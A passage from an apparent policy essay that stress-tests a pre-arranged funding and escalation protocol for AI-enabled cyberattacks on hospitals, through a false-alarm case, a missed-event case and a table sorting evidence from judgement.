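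Hospitals receive a warning within two hours. By the third day most have patched the software, and some have postponed appointments to do so. On the fifth day, investigators find that one intruder was a former employee with a working password. The break-ins are unrelated, so the stop rule applies and $5 million goes back to the fund.

The fund has paid $15 million, and hospitals and patients have borne the disruption. The developer pays only its usual levy, because the trigger for restriction never fired. The hospitals still have their patches and now know which backups don't work.

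The reviewers then need to decide whether this was bad luck or a fault in the trigger. Here it was a fault, because shared software is poor evidence that two break-ins are linked. The revised trigger also requires investigators to find matching technical traces. If the same attackers had broken into both hospitals and then given up, the reviewers should have left the trigger unchanged.

### Case two: a missed event

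A different model, whose weights anyone can download, gets through the mock network in only 1 of 10 runs, so the readiness trigger doesn't fire. Attackers then run it with ten times the testers' computing budget. They break into a company that supplies laboratory software, and 12 hospitals turn away emergency patients from the first night. Investigators have no earlier break-ins to link.

The duty officer uses the backstop the next morning. The $20 million is available at once, but nobody has signed contracts with response teams, so the teams take four days to arrive instead of one. Their help prevents $120 million of harm instead of $200 million. Patients, hospitals and their insurers bear the remaining $880 million. The regulator can't do anything useful through the developer, because the attackers have their own copy of the model.

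The backstop is needed because fixed rules miss events their designers didn't expect, as the pandemic insurance missed Ebola in Congo. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found similar gaps when they checked rules for reporting AI incidents against ten cases. California's law, for example, counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. It also treats each incident separately, so a series of small incidents with the same cause may never become reportable. EU rules already require banks to combine related incidents, and the protocol's count of linked break-ins uses the same idea.

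The reviewers attribute the missed event to the test. Anterola and colleagues note that models' success on the 32-step attack kept rising with the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. The testers therefore raise their computing budget and add suppliers' software to the mock network. They leave the trigger for help unchanged because no rule based on earlier break-ins could have caught an attack that wasn't preceded by any.

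### What rests on evidence and what on judgement

| Part of the protocol | Support from humanitarian practice | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages, with paperwork ready | On the Jamuna in 2020, cash payments began three days after activation | Whether hospitals and contractors would be as quick |
| Money set aside | In the 2026 El Niño, the plan with funding started before the appeals | The size of the fund, and the levy |
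| Help before the damage | Randomised trials found modest gains from earlier cash | The value of an early warning or patch |
| Backstop | A committee released money for Ebola when the fixed criteria did not | How much one officer may spend |
| Deadline for appeals | Malawi's payout took months to correct without a set procedure | The three-day limit |
| Stop rule | Some practitioners recommend it, but nobody has tested it in a trial | Whether 14 quiet days mean the attackers have stopped |
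| Trigger values | Only the method of working backwards from harm | Every number |
| Restriction on a developer | None | All of it |

Drills could replace some of this judgement with evidence. The Climate Centre recommends regular simulation exercises for relief plans, and a cyber agency could run one with a few dozen hospitals before any real alarm. The exercise would show whether the hospitals can patch their systems in three days and whether the duty officer can reach them at night. It can't show how often two linked break-ins lead to ten closed emergency departments, so the agency would still have to treat that rate as a guess and record every case that tests it.
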